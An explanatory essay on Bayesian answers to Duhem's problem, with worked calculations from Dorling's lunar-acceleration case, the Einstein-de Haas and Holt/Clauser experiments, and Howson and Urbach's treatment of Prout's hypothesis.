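# Bayesian answers to Duhem's problem: how blame for a failed prediction divides between a core hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions

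## Duhem's problem and the probability needed to follow the answers

Duhem's problem is the question of which assumption to give up when a prediction fails. Scientists almost never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They combine a core hypothesis, the claim they care about and would abandon last, with auxiliary hypotheses about instruments, background conditions and anything else the prediction depends on. If the prediction is false, at least one of these hypotheses must be false, but the failure alone doesn't show which. The problem is named after Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who stated it at the end of the nineteenth century. Since 1979, several philosophers, including Jon Dorling, Colin Howson, Peter Urbach and Michael Strevens, have tried to answer it by using probability theory to work out how much confidence each hypothesis should lose.

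The usual illustration is the orbit of Uranus, which astronomers knew by the 1840s did not match their calculations. Those calculations rested on Newton's theory of gravitation and on the assumption that no unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption and worked out where an eighth planet would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted place, according to *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies 1995). Mercury's orbit showed a similar discrepancy. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, advanced faster than Newton's theory allowed, by about 41 arcseconds per century on Simon Newcomb's figure of 1898. Le Verrier again blamed the assumption and postulated a planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but there was no such planet. In 1915 Einstein's general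 relativity yielded an advance of 42.89 arcseconds, within Newcomb's margin of error and without an extra planet, so in this case the blame fell on Newton's theory.

### What Duhem and Quine claimed

Duhem first published his claim in 1894, twelve years before the book that made it famous, *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (Brenner 1990, *Holism a century ago*). The full argument is in the book's chapter *Physical Theory and Experiment*. One of its examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener, who set out to refute Franz Neumann's proposition that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. If Neumann was right, two interfering beams should have produced alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed, among much else, that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the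 intensity of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that someone who measured intensity by mean potential energy instead could keep Neumann's proposition and accept the missing bands.

Duhem concluded from cases like this that a physicist can only test hypotheses as a group. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from its effects on the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and check each wheel.

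Duhem thought that physicists choose using "good sense", by which he meant reasons that do not come from logic but still make some choices unreasonable. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles for years, adding one correction after another. He gave up after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, the reverse of what the particle theory implied. Logic did not compel Biot to stop, since he could have changed another assumption about how matter acts on the particles, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Duhem admitted that such reasons are vague and do not strike everyone at the same time, so two camps can disagree for a long time, each sure that it is the one showing good sense.

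Duhem's appeal to good sense is a thin answer. Gillies accepts the idea but regards it as a starting point for analysis, and he notes that Duhem himself, despite his great logical ability, rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* is more critical, saying that the cases of Neptune and Vulcan suggest good sense offers little help, if any. That seems right, at least for anyone who has to decide before the outcome is known, because looking for Vulcan was sensible.

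Duhem confined his claim to physics and similarly theory-laden work, and thought that physiologists could often test a hypothesis directly. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine dropped this restriction in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", which he took to be the whole of science. One can hold any statement true, whatever the evidence, by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, even by pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic. By the same reasoning, any statement can be revised. On Quine's account, people avoid wild revisions because they naturally tend to disturb the total system as little as possible. This describes how people behave, but not how far their confidence in each statement ought to fall.

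Gillies thinks that Quine goes too far. Adams and Le Verrier needed many assumptions to compute the orbit of Uranus, but the claim that bees make honey from nectar was not one of them. He also thinks that a few physical laws can be tested more or less alone. For example, enough observed positions of a planet that do not lie on an ellipse would refute Kepler's first law. So the group of hypotheses under test is usually large but limited. This matters because the Bayesian treatments all assume that one can say which hypotheses might be at fault.

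Most later philosophers have agreed with Quine that the difficulty reaches well beyond physics. AI forecasters face it too. Suppose a forecaster's core hypothesis is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive within a few years. To derive a checkable prediction for next year, the forecaster needs auxiliary assumptions, for instance that a certain benchmark measures the abilities that matter, or that companies adopt AI systems soon after they work. If the prediction fails, people who hold the core hypothesis can keep it and reject the assumption about the benchmark. Forecasters who expect a long wait can do the same when AI reaches a milestone earlier than they predicted.

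It helps to separate three things that discussions of Duhem and Quine often run together, as Strevens does in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001):

- **Duhem's thesis** is the logical point that evidence refutes only conjunctions of hypotheses.
- **The Quine-Duhem thesis** is the much stronger claim that there is no principled way to divide the blame within the conjunction.
- **The Quine-Duhem problem** is the question of what does determine the division.

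One can accept Duhem's thesis and reject the Quine-Duhem thesis, and the Bayesians do: they offer a solution to the problem. Duhem, with his appeal to good sense, arguably belongs on their side. Sociologists of science who hold that career interests and politics settle where the blame goes need something closer to the Quine-Duhem thesis. (The labels are not uniform. Gillies uses "Duhem-Quine thesis" for a milder combination that keeps good sense in.)

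### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesians measure degrees of belief with probabilities between 0 and 1. The prior of a hypothesis is its probability before one learns the result, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the result assuming the hypothesis is true. Likelihood and posterior can differ greatly, though they are easily confused, because a hypothesis may make a result almost certain and still be very improbable.

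Conditionalization is the rule for getting from prior to posterior probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as listing the possibilities so that exactly one of them holds, setting the probability of every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and multiplying the other probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The new probability of any claim is the sum of the new probabilities of the possibilities in which it is true. Rescaling preserves ratios, so someone who found one surviving possibility twice as probable as another still does.

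For a single hypothesis the arithmetic is simplest in odds. The odds on X, written o(X), are the probability that X is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. Bayes' rule then reads:

o(X given E) = o(X) × P(E if X is true) / P(E if X is false)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

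None of this determines what the prior should be. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the probability axioms, while objective Bayesians add further constraints, and they have never settled the dispute.

Two hypotheses are independent if learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is then the product of their separate probabilities. Independence is plausible for Newton's theory and the number of planets, but not in some other cases, such as when someone trusts an auxiliary mainly because the core hypothesis suggests it.

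### Four combinations, one of them eliminated

Let T be the core hypothesis, A the auxiliary and E the observed result, where T and A together implied that E would not happen. If there are many auxiliaries, A is the claim that all of them are true, so "A is false" means that at least one of them is false. Other papers use different letters, and sometimes the letters stand for different things. Cuonzo's *A Paradox Concerning Science and Knowledge* (2006), for example, uses e for the result that the hypotheses predicted, so the failure is "not e".

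Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, challenges the treatment of A as something true or false, arguing that auxiliaries work more like instruments, which are reliable or unreliable for a given job. The standard formula linking a pendulum's length and period to gravity is strictly false because it ignores how widely the pendulum swings, yet it served well in tests of Newton's theory of gravity against that of Christiaan Huygens. A Bayesian can accommodate much of this by wording A carefully, for example as "the formula is accurate enough for small swings", which is true and is all the test needed.

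T and A can each be true or false, which gives four combinations. In the Uranus example, an astronomer gives Newton's theory (T) a probability of 0.8 and the absence of an unseen planet (A) a probability of 0.75, and regards the two as independent. These figures are chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. E is the irregular orbit of Uranus. Multiplying each combination's prior by the probability of E given that combination gives its weight, and dividing each weight by the total of all four gives the posteriors.

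The combination in which T and A are both true has the largest prior, 0.60, but its likelihood is zero because T and A together ruled out E. Observing E eliminates only that combination, which is Duhem's thesis in probabilistic form. T is true in only one of the three remaining combinations, so the posterior probability of T depends on how probable that one is, given E, relative to the other two.

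Their weights depend on how probable each makes E. Let q be the probability of E if A is false. As a simplification, q is the same whether or not T is true: an unseen planet would disturb Uranus about as much under a rival theory of gravity as under Newton's. That leaves the case in which Newton is wrong and there is no unseen planet. The quantity r compares it with q:

r = P(E if T is false and A is true) / P(E if A is false)

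If r is near 0, the rivals to T, combined with A, also imply that Uranus should keep to its calculated path, so E counts against them as much as it does against T. If r is 1, they account for the irregular orbit as well as an unseen planet would. The likelihood in the third row of the table is therefore r times q, and q cancels when the weights are rescaled.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Posterior if r = 1 | Posterior if r = 0 |
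|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.20 | q | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| T false, A true | 0.15 | r × q | 0.375 | 0 |
| T false, A false | 0.05 | q | 0.125 | 0.20 |

With r at 1, T falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and A from 0.75 to 0.375. With r at 0, A falls to zero and T stays at 0.8. In that case E refutes A whether or not T is true, and because T and A were independent, losing A doesn't change the probability of T. The priors are the same in both columns. The calculation gives T no privilege for being the core hypothesis. Gershman (2018) observes in *How to never be wrong* that the probability calculus treats central and auxiliary hypotheses alike, and that they differ only in their priors and likelihoods.

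It is hard to settle on a value for r because "T is false" is a catch-all that covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of. Astronomers in 1898 could not have known that the catch-all for Mercury included general relativity, which fits the anomaly closely and would have raised r, perhaps above 1.

Once E is observed, T and A cannot both be true, so they are no longer independent and later evidence about one bears on the other. Suppose the astronomer with r at 1, whose confidence in Newton has fallen to 0.5, now learns that there is an unseen planet. Only the rows in which A is false remain, with posteriors of 0.50 and 0.125, and the probability of T returns to 0.8. The sighting of Neptune restored confidence in Newton's theory in this way, and raised it somewhat further because Adams and Le Verrier had used the theory to calculate where to look. In Mercury's case, each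 fruitless search for Vulcan made the planet's existence less probable and so moved some of the blame back onto Newton's theory, though Le Verrier died convinced that Vulcan was there.

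## Dorling: blame depends on how well rival theories explain the result

In *Bayesian Personalism, the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes, and Duhem's Problem* (1979), Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science at the University of Amsterdam, estimated r for a real case, the motion of the moon. Many readers of Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend had concluded from the history of science that scientists disregard failed predictions out of dogmatism. Dorling wanted to know whether a rational person who held the beliefs of the time would have disregarded them too.

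### The moon's acceleration

Ancient eclipse records show that the moon has been getting further ahead of where it would be at a constant speed. Astronomers detected this gain, called the moon's secular acceleration, well before 1800. According to *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon* (Van Flandern, 1970), they put it at about 10 arcseconds times the square of the time in centuries. Over twenty centuries that comes to about 4,000 arcseconds, a little more than twice the moon's apparent width.

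In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory. The other planets are slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular. This reduces, on average, how strongly the sun pulls the moon away from the Earth, so the moon moves closer and orbits faster. According to *Adams*, a chapter in Robert Ball's *Great Astronomers*, astronomers regarded this as a great triumph, and nobody questioned it for about fifty years.

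John Couch Adams found the mistake in 1853. Laplace had assumed that the rate at which the moon sweeps out area around the Earth never changes permanently. The sun speeds the moon up on one part of its path and slows it down on the next, and normally the two effects cancel. In *On the secular variation of the moon's mean motion*, Adams showed that they don't quite cancel while the shape of the Earth's orbit is changing. Other mathematicians had carried Laplace's series much further, one to terms of the seventh order, but they kept his assumption, so the extra terms did not help. With the correction, Newton's theory yielded an acceleration of about 6 arcseconds instead of 10.

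The correction was controversial at first, and an error by Adams would have explained the discrepancy without casting doubt on Newton's theory or the assumptions about the moon. But in *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862), Arthur Cayley used a different method and got results that agreed precisely with Adams's, so the discrepancy still counted as a failed prediction.

Astronomers could also blame the assumption, made by both Laplace and Adams, that friction from the tides had a negligible effect on the Earth's rotation. They told the time by that rotation, so if the tides were slowing it, the moon would appear to speed up. Astronomers now dropped this assumption and kept Newton's theory. They were right to do so, because the tides do slow the Earth's rotation.

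Dorling (1982) returned to the case in a typescript, *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, and called it almost a perfect controlled experiment for a philosopher. Newton's theory and the observations were the same before and after Adams's correction, and only the calculation that connected them changed. Yet astronomers treated the apparent success as strong evidence for Newton and the failure as a minor embarrassment.

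### The two formulas

Let T be the part of Newton's theory that Laplace and Adams used. Let A be the assumption that tidal friction, and anything else that might alter the Earth's rotation, is too small to matter. Let E be the observed acceleration. After the correction, T and A together ruled out E.

The calculation keeps the simplifying assumptions made for Uranus: T and A are independent, and E has probability q whenever A is false and r × q if only A is true. Averaging over the two possibilities for A gives the likelihoods:

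P(E if T is true) = P(A) × 0 + P(not-A) × q

P(E if T is false) = P(A) × r × q + P(not-A) × q

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on T by the first of these divided by the second. The q cancels. Dividing top and bottom by P(not-A) then leaves the posterior odds on T, written o'(T):

o'(T) = o(T) / (1 + r × o(A))

For A, the averaging runs over the two possibilities for T. If A is true, the probability of E is P(not-T) × r × q, because T cannot be true as well. If A is false, it is q. So:

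o'(A) = r × P(not-T) × o(A)

For Uranus, the prior odds are 4 on T and 3 on A, and r is 1. The first formula then gives posterior odds on T of 4 / (1 + 3) = 1, which matches the probability of 0.5 in the earlier table.

In both formulas, the factor by which a hypothesis's odds change does not depend on its own prior. The factor for T depends on r and the odds on A, and the factor for A depends on r and the probability of T. So a high prior for Newton's theory increases the proportion by which the odds on A fall, without reducing the proportional fall in the theory's own odds.

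For a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century, Dorling set P(T) at 0.9, P(A) at 0.6 and r at 1/50. The odds are then 9 on T and 1.5 on A:

o'(T) = 9 / (1 + 1.5/50) = 9 / 1.03 = 8.74, a probability of 0.897

o'(A) = 1/50 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.003, a probability of about 0.003

The failed prediction lowers the odds of Newton's theory (T) by 3% and the odds of the assumption about tidal friction (A) by 99.8%. T was one and a half times as probable as A before the failure and is 300 times as probable afterwards. So an astronomer with these beliefs who blamed the tidal assumption and kept trusting Newton's theory was following the rules of probability. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, sets out the same calculation line by line, but denies that it solves Duhem's problem, because a scientist with the reverse beliefs would be just as consistent in blaming Newton's theory.

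### Where the figures come from

The value of r matters most, and Dorling gives a physical argument for it. Most serious alternatives to Newton's theory in the mid-nineteenth century had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, and such a theory should not make the moon speed up over the centuries any more than Newton's does. Some theories, such as those in which gravity takes time to travel, did produce a lasting acceleration, but it was far too large. Laplace had shown that, in one attractive class of these theories, gravity would have to travel enormously faster than light to keep the effect small enough.

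A scientist who considered that Newton might be wrong would therefore have given only a small share of that probability to theories that made the moon speed up by roughly the right amount. Dorling puts this share, r, at 2% and thinks that generous. The figure is his guess at how a scientist of the time would have divided his confidence among the known rivals and theories nobody had thought of. The allowance for unconceived theories is the weakest part because, as with Mercury, nobody knows what they would predict. But the result is not very sensitive to r. If r were 1/10, five times Dorling's figure, the probability of T would fall to 0.887 and that of A to 0.015.

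The prior of 0.9 for T is less of a historical claim than it looks, because the probability of Newton's theory depends on how much one includes in it. No nineteenth-century astronomer was committed to the theory at arbitrarily small distances or over infinite time. Dorling includes in T only what the calculation of the moon's motion required. He says that whether a given scientist's prior was 0.6 or 0.9 is therefore a question about the scope of T, not an empirical one.

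The prior for A is different because it implies a claim, true or false, about how a scientist would have bet. Dorling thinks it varied from a little under a half to about 0.99. He doubts it could have been much lower, because scientists seldom rely on an auxiliary they think is probably false unless they cannot calculate anything without it.

Dorling also defends the assumption of independence. Whether tides slow the Earth has little to do with whether Newton's law of gravity is right, and he believes that wording the auxiliary carefully enough would make it independent of the core hypothesis in every realistic example he has examined.

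The 1979 calculation had one more input, which later turned out to be unnecessary. Dorling gave E a probability of 1/20 if A is false, because an unknown disturbance could have produced an acceleration of almost any size, and to match the observed one it had to have the right sign and be accurate to within 10%. The probability was the same whether or not Newton was right, because nobody had a good enough theory of the disturbance to refine the estimate. If A is true and T is false, the probability of E is 1/1000, which is the 2% chance that the correct theory predicts roughly the right amount of acceleration, multiplied by a 1/20 chance that it then gives the right figure.

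So the three nonzero likelihoods are 1/20, 1/20 and 1/1000, and each contains the factor 1/20, which cancels in the likelihood ratio. If Dorling had used 1/10 or 1/2 instead, the posteriors would have been the same. In 1979 he thought that the precision of astronomical predictions helped to explain why Newton's theory lost so little. By 1982 he had concluded that the precision was irrelevant, and that the same thing would happen with a purely qualitative prediction.

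Precision matters when a prediction succeeds. As long as Laplace's calculation stood, T and A together implied E, so their joint likelihood was 1, while the other three likelihoods each contained a factor of 1/20. *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the Bayesian approach, reports that in Dorling's calculation for this case the probability of T rises from 0.9 to 0.996 and that of A from 0.6 to 0.964. The odds on Newton go up by a factor of about 30. With a precision factor of 1/2 instead of 1/20, T would have risen only to 0.97. Dorling explains the astronomers' lopsided reactions by the fact that agreement with an exact figure is hard to get by luck, while a disagreement that other theories share is very weak evidence against any one of them.

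### How much the priors matter

In 1979 Dorling wrote that his paper was an attack on the cavalier attitude to refutation that he saw in Lakatos, Feyerabend and some followers of Kuhn. *The Duhem Problem* quotes him as saying that this attitude is justified only under stringent conditions, including that T is substantially more probable than not and that no plausible rival can readily explain the result.

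By 1982 he had found that the first condition matters much less than the second. He tried the lunar calculation for two astronomers, one who starts out almost certain that tidal friction is negligible and one who starts out more confident of that than of Newton's theory. The table shows his results and what the same formulas yield if r is 1.

| Prior of T | Prior of A | T after E if r = 1/50 | A after E if r = 1/50 | T after E if r = 1 | A after E if r = 1 |
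|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

In the second and third rows, A starts out more probable than T. A still loses far more probability than T when r is 1/50, but T loses more when r is 1, even though the priors are the same. Dorling expected the third row to surprise most philosophers. He thought it might well describe some astronomers of the time, who were less confident in Newton's theory than most and took seriously the objection that tidal friction could not be large enough.

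Dorling concluded that when several hypotheses are jointly refuted, how much probability each one loses depends far more on how well its alternatives explain the result than on how probable it was beforehand. The most probable hypothesis therefore will not, in general, lose the least probability. In the lunar case, the decisive figure is the 2% of rivals that could explain the acceleration without tidal friction.

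The formulas also show how far this goes. After E, T can be true only if A is false, and A can be true only if T is false. Comparing the weights of those two combinations gives:

P(T after E) / P(A after E) = o(T) / (r × o(A))

T ends up more probable than A if the prior odds on T exceed r times the prior odds on A. If r is 1, T must have been more probable to begin with. If r is 1/50, T ends up more probable as long as the prior odds on A were less than fifty times those on T. The priors still matter, but a small r can outweigh a large difference between them.

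Most of the blame can fall on A even when T is improbable. If Newton's theory had started at 0.1 and A at 0.6, the failure would have lowered T only to 0.097, while A would have dropped to 0.026. An astronomer with these probabilities would not have good reason to believe Newton's theory, but the failure would give him almost no reason to believe it any less, because the result would have been about equally surprising on nearly every other theory he took seriously.

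Dorling warns that the size of a loss can be hard to judge from probabilities. In the second row of the table, the odds on T fall by two thirds, though its probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.75. A drop from 0.95 to 0.85 and a drop from 0.75 to 0.25 both triple the chance that the hypothesis is false, though the second looks much worse. He therefore prefers to compare hypotheses by the factor that multiplies their odds. By that measure, the second row shows real damage to Newton's theory. Even an r of 1/50 gives T little protection once the odds on A approach 100.

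Michael Strevens later proposed a formula that uses only the priors; *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two approaches, prefers Dorling's.

### When a rival already predicted the awkward fact

Scientists sometimes design an experiment so that T and its main rival make opposite predictions. In such a crucial experiment, if the result goes against T, the rival predicted it and r is about 1. The formulas then reduce to:

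o'(T) = P(not-A) × o(T)

o'(A) = P(not-T) × o(A)

Now the more probable hypothesis does lose proportionally less, as common sense suggests. Given the failed prediction, T can be true only if A is false, so the fraction of its odds that T keeps is at most the prior probability that A was false.

When two major theories compete, the formulas still give an answer, but it depends mainly on the priors, and supporters of rival theories are unlikely to agree on those. *The Duhem Problem* overstates the difficulty when it argues that the Bayesian approach fails scientists in this case, where they most need help.

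Dorling thinks social scientists are usually in this position, because they can easily find a plausible rival theory that predicts the result their own theory got wrong. His first example is Karl Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards under capitalism would decline over the long run, but they rose. A Marxist could reply that some auxiliary had failed, for example that workers had gained more power within the system than Marx expected, or that capitalists had read his book and changed their behavior. But Marx needed to be nearly certain that nothing of the kind would happen, since otherwise he could not have predicted the revolution. And almost any rival theory made rising living standards likely.

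Suppose a Marxist gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.95. With r at 1, the odds on the theory fall from 9 to 0.45, a probability of 0.31. A Marxist who started at 0.99 would end at 0.83. That may feel like vindication, but these odds have also fallen to a twentieth of what they were.

Dorling's second example is Freud's interpretation of a patient's dream about white wolves. (Dorling attributes the dream to little Hans, but the dreamer was the patient known as the Wolf Man.) Freud concluded that the patient had seen his parents having sex when he was very young. In Dorling's telling, the parents denied it, and Freud could respond that they had repressed the memory. He would then be giving up the auxiliary assumption that their report was reliable. But if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest, their denial is almost certain, so r is again close to 1 and the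 denial seriously damages the theory.

This example also makes the assumption of independence harder to defend. Repression is part of Freud's own theory, so someone who accepts the theory will find it easier to believe that the parents repressed something. Dorling admits the problem and proposes specifying, without relying on the theory, the circumstances in which people like these parents would be unable to admit what had happened, then asking how likely those circumstances were. One can ask what Freud himself, before anyone questioned the parents, would have expected them to say. If he would have expected an honest answer, he cannot later assign a high prior probability to repression.

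Dorling's contrast is really between high and low values of r, and the subject matter is only a rough guide to which applies. The value is near 1 for a crucial experiment in physics, and would be low for a social scientist whose competitors were all equally wrong about some event.

### How a failed prediction can raise confidence in the theory

So far the probability of E, given that A is false, has been the same whether T is true or not. Dorling drops this assumption for cases in which the result contains more information than the bare failure of the prediction. Richard Jeffrey, in his restatement of Dorling's work, *Methodology*, writes the general formula with an extra term t:

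o'(T) = o(T) × t / (1 + r × o(A))

Here t is the probability of E if T is true and A is false, divided by its probability if both are false. It measures how much better T explains the result than its rivals do when A is false. Now r compares only the two cases in which T is false. In the lunar example, t is 1. If t is greater than 1 + r × o(A), the odds on T go up, even though T and A together implied that E would not happen.

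Dorling's most striking example is an experiment in which Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas tested the idea that magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. If it does, magnetizing a freely hanging iron rod should make it turn a little. According to Dorling, the result matched the theory's prediction except for a factor of 2. The calculation was too simple to contain a mistake, and nobody could think of a physical disturbance to explain the discrepancy. Physicists attributed it to some unknown cause and regarded the experiment as strong support for the theory. Relativistic quantum mechanics later explained the missing factor.

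A is the assumption that there was no mysterious extra cause, and Dorling puts the odds on it at 1,000 or more. With odds that high, an ordinary refutation would devastate the theory unless r was tiny. Here r is 1, because the mysterious cause does nothing to help rival theories explain why the rod turned. But the theory of circulating currents makes a result of about this size likely, and without the currents it would be extremely improbable. Suppose the probability of the result is close to 1 if the theory is true and A is false, and one in 10,000 if the theory is false. Then t is 10,000, and the odds on the theory increase by a factor of 10,000 / 1,001, or about 10. A physicist who gave the theory a probability of 0.5 before the result would give it 0.91 afterwards, and the probability of A would fall from 0.999 to 0.09.

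The argument depends on comparing two very small numbers. The odds on the theory would barely change if the probability of the result on the rival theories were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, but they would fall if the odds on A were 100,000. Dorling says that the probability on the rival theories was considerably less than one in 1,000, which is plausible, but he says only that the odds on A were at least 1,000. So physicists were right to count the experiment in the theory's favour only if they thought an unexplained factor of 2 was more probable than the whole effect appearing without the currents.

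Less dramatic cases are common. A theory may predict the right kind of effect but the wrong amount, when some overlooked influence could easily have changed it. Or the prediction may rest on a long calculation in which an error is likely even after careful checking. Dorling adds the case of a Marxist who correctly predicts an unlikely revolution and gets only the date wrong. Dorling had not noticed the possibility until Hal Caswell, of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, pointed it out after applying the 1979 analysis to some results in his own field, evolutionary biology.

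The physicists' confidence in the theory rose because they learned what the rod did. If they had learned only that the prediction was wrong, their confidence should have dropped. Other results, such as a rod that didn't move, would also have lowered it. Scientists therefore can't design an experiment that will support their theory whatever happens.

A theory can also gain support from a crucial experiment that appears to favour its rival, if A was probably false from the start. Dorling's example is the advance of Mercury's perihelion. General relativity matched the accepted figure almost exactly, while a competing theory by Carl Brans and Robert Dicke differed by about 5 arcseconds. Dicke argued that the accepted figure was derived from many other astronomical quantities, and that astronomers had repeatedly had to revise such figures by comparable amounts. He also identified possible disturbing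 effects that would bring the figure closer to his own prediction. If he was right, a theory that matched the accepted figure exactly was probably matching an incorrect value. Dorling thinks this reasoning was sound and made the agreement weak evidence against general relativity, even though other measurements later forced physicists to abandon the Brans-Dicke theory.

But the formula sets a demanding condition. If the accepted figure is inaccurate, the result must be more probable on the Brans-Dicke theory than on general relativity, and the difference between the two probabilities must exceed the odds that the figure is accurate. Someone who thought the figure as likely to be right as wrong could not have used Dicke's argument, because even odds equal 1 and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

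### Two experiments that disagreed

Dorling's last case involves two experiments that tested quantum theory against local hidden-variable theories and got opposite results. Local hidden-variable theories hold that particles carry definite properties and that distant events cannot influence one another instantaneously. Quantum theory predicts correlations between measurements on separated particles that these theories rule out. According to Dorling, Richard Holt did not find the correlations, but John Clauser did, using slightly different equipment. Clauser examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got Holt's result when he used it himself. Holt did not publish his results, and physicists took Clauser's published results as excellent evidence for quantum theory.

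Dorling deliberately chose figures that make this hard to justify, though he suspected they were not far from the truth. He supposed that both men hoped to refute quantum theory, and that they gave it a probability of 0.45 and the hidden-variable theories 0.55. He also supposed that they trusted Holt's apparatus more, giving it a 0.8 probability of being sensitive enough to detect the correlations, against 0.5 for Clauser's.

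Take T to be quantum theory and A the assumption that Holt's apparatus was sensitive enough. T and A together implied that the correlations would appear. If either is false there is nothing for Holt to see, so his result is certain and r is 1. The formulas for a crucial experiment apply:

o'(T) = 0.2 × 0.45/0.55 = 0.164, a probability of 0.14

o'(A) = 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, a probability of 0.69

Holt got the result he had hoped for, and it made quantum theory much less probable. It also reduced his confidence in his equipment, because an insensitive apparatus would have produced the same result. The probability that he had missed real correlations was now more than 30%. In Dorling's reconstruction, this is why Holt held back from publishing.

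Clauser then found the correlations. Dorling supposes that the early data were only moderately strong, with a 1% chance that the correlations were a fluctuation. If quantum theory is true and Clauser's apparatus works, the result has a probability of 1, and otherwise it has a probability of 0.01. Since the apparatus has an even chance of working:

P(result if quantum theory is true) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

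P(result if quantum theory is false) = 0.01

The likelihood ratio of 50.5 raises the odds on quantum theory from 0.164 to 8.3, which is a probability of 0.89. The probability that Clauser's apparatus works rises from 0.5 to 0.94.

Confidence in Holt's apparatus falls sharply. If quantum theory is true, his apparatus must have missed the correlations, so the probability that it was sensitive enough cannot exceed the 11% left for the hidden-variable theories. Dorling puts the probability of sufficient sensitivity at about 7%, but his own inputs yield 8.6%. The calculation has to use the original priors and both results together, because T and A are no longer independent after the first experiment.

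The physicists in the example initially favoured hidden variables and trusted Holt's equipment more than Clauser's, and Holt's result strengthened their initial view. Clauser's result still led them to reject hidden variables, because an experimenter can easily miss a real correlation, whereas faulty equipment is very unlikely to produce the specific correlations that quantum theory predicts. The example puts the chance of such a spurious correlation at 1%. If it had been 20%, the likelihood ratio would have been only 3, and the probability of quantum theory would have reached just 0.33.

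## Howson and Urbach: Prout's hypothesis and rational differences of opinion

In the lunar case, Newton's theory lost little because its rivals could hardly explain the result either. In their textbook *Scientific Reasoning*, first published in 1989, Colin Howson and Peter Urbach (2005) apply Dorling's method to a chemical hypothesis that lacked this advantage. Both were students of Lakatos before they became leading Bayesians (Hartmann 2024). Lakatos had used the same example to show how a theory can survive an apparent refutation.

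### The weight of chlorine

In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the other elements are built from hydrogen, so that every atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many of the measured weights came close, but chlorine's was about 35.83 rather than the predicted 36. On a scale where hydrogen weighs 0.125, boron's was 0.829 rather than 0.875. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Prout and the chemist Thomas Thomson attributed the discrepancies to experimental error and proposed adjusting the figures to fit the hypothesis.

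Prout based his correction on the densities of gases compared with air. Humphry Davy's figure for muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, was 1.278, and two French physicists had found the same value. But Prout had just revised the figures for oxygen and nitrogen, and he supposed that Davy's figure was wrong in the same proportion because the experiments were similar. Correcting it raised it to about 1.2845 and gave chlorine a density of 2.5, which is 36 times hydrogen's. Thomson had measured chlorine's density as 2.483, and Prout thought this close enough to support his own figure.

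In Howson and Urbach's calculation, T is Prout's hypothesis and A is the assumption that the methods were accurate enough and the chemicals pure enough to give chlorine's true weight. E is the measured value of 35.83. The priors are 0.9 for T and 0.6 for A, because chemists like Prout and Thomson seem to have been fairly certain of the hypothesis and only somewhat confident in the measurements. The calculation treats T and A as independent.

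If T is false, atomic weights need not follow any rule. Treating the hundred two-decimal values between 35 and 36 as equally likely gives 35.83 a probability of 0.01, whether or not the measurements are accurate. If T is true and the measurements are faulty, the probability is 0.02. The higher value makes sense, since a faulty measurement of a true weight of 36 should still tend to be near 36.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of E | Posterior | Posterior if 0.02 becomes 0.002 |
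|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.878 | 0.419 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.349 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.233 |

The probability of T falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while that of A falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Chemists who started with these opinions were therefore right to keep Prout's hypothesis and distrust the measured atomic weight of chlorine.

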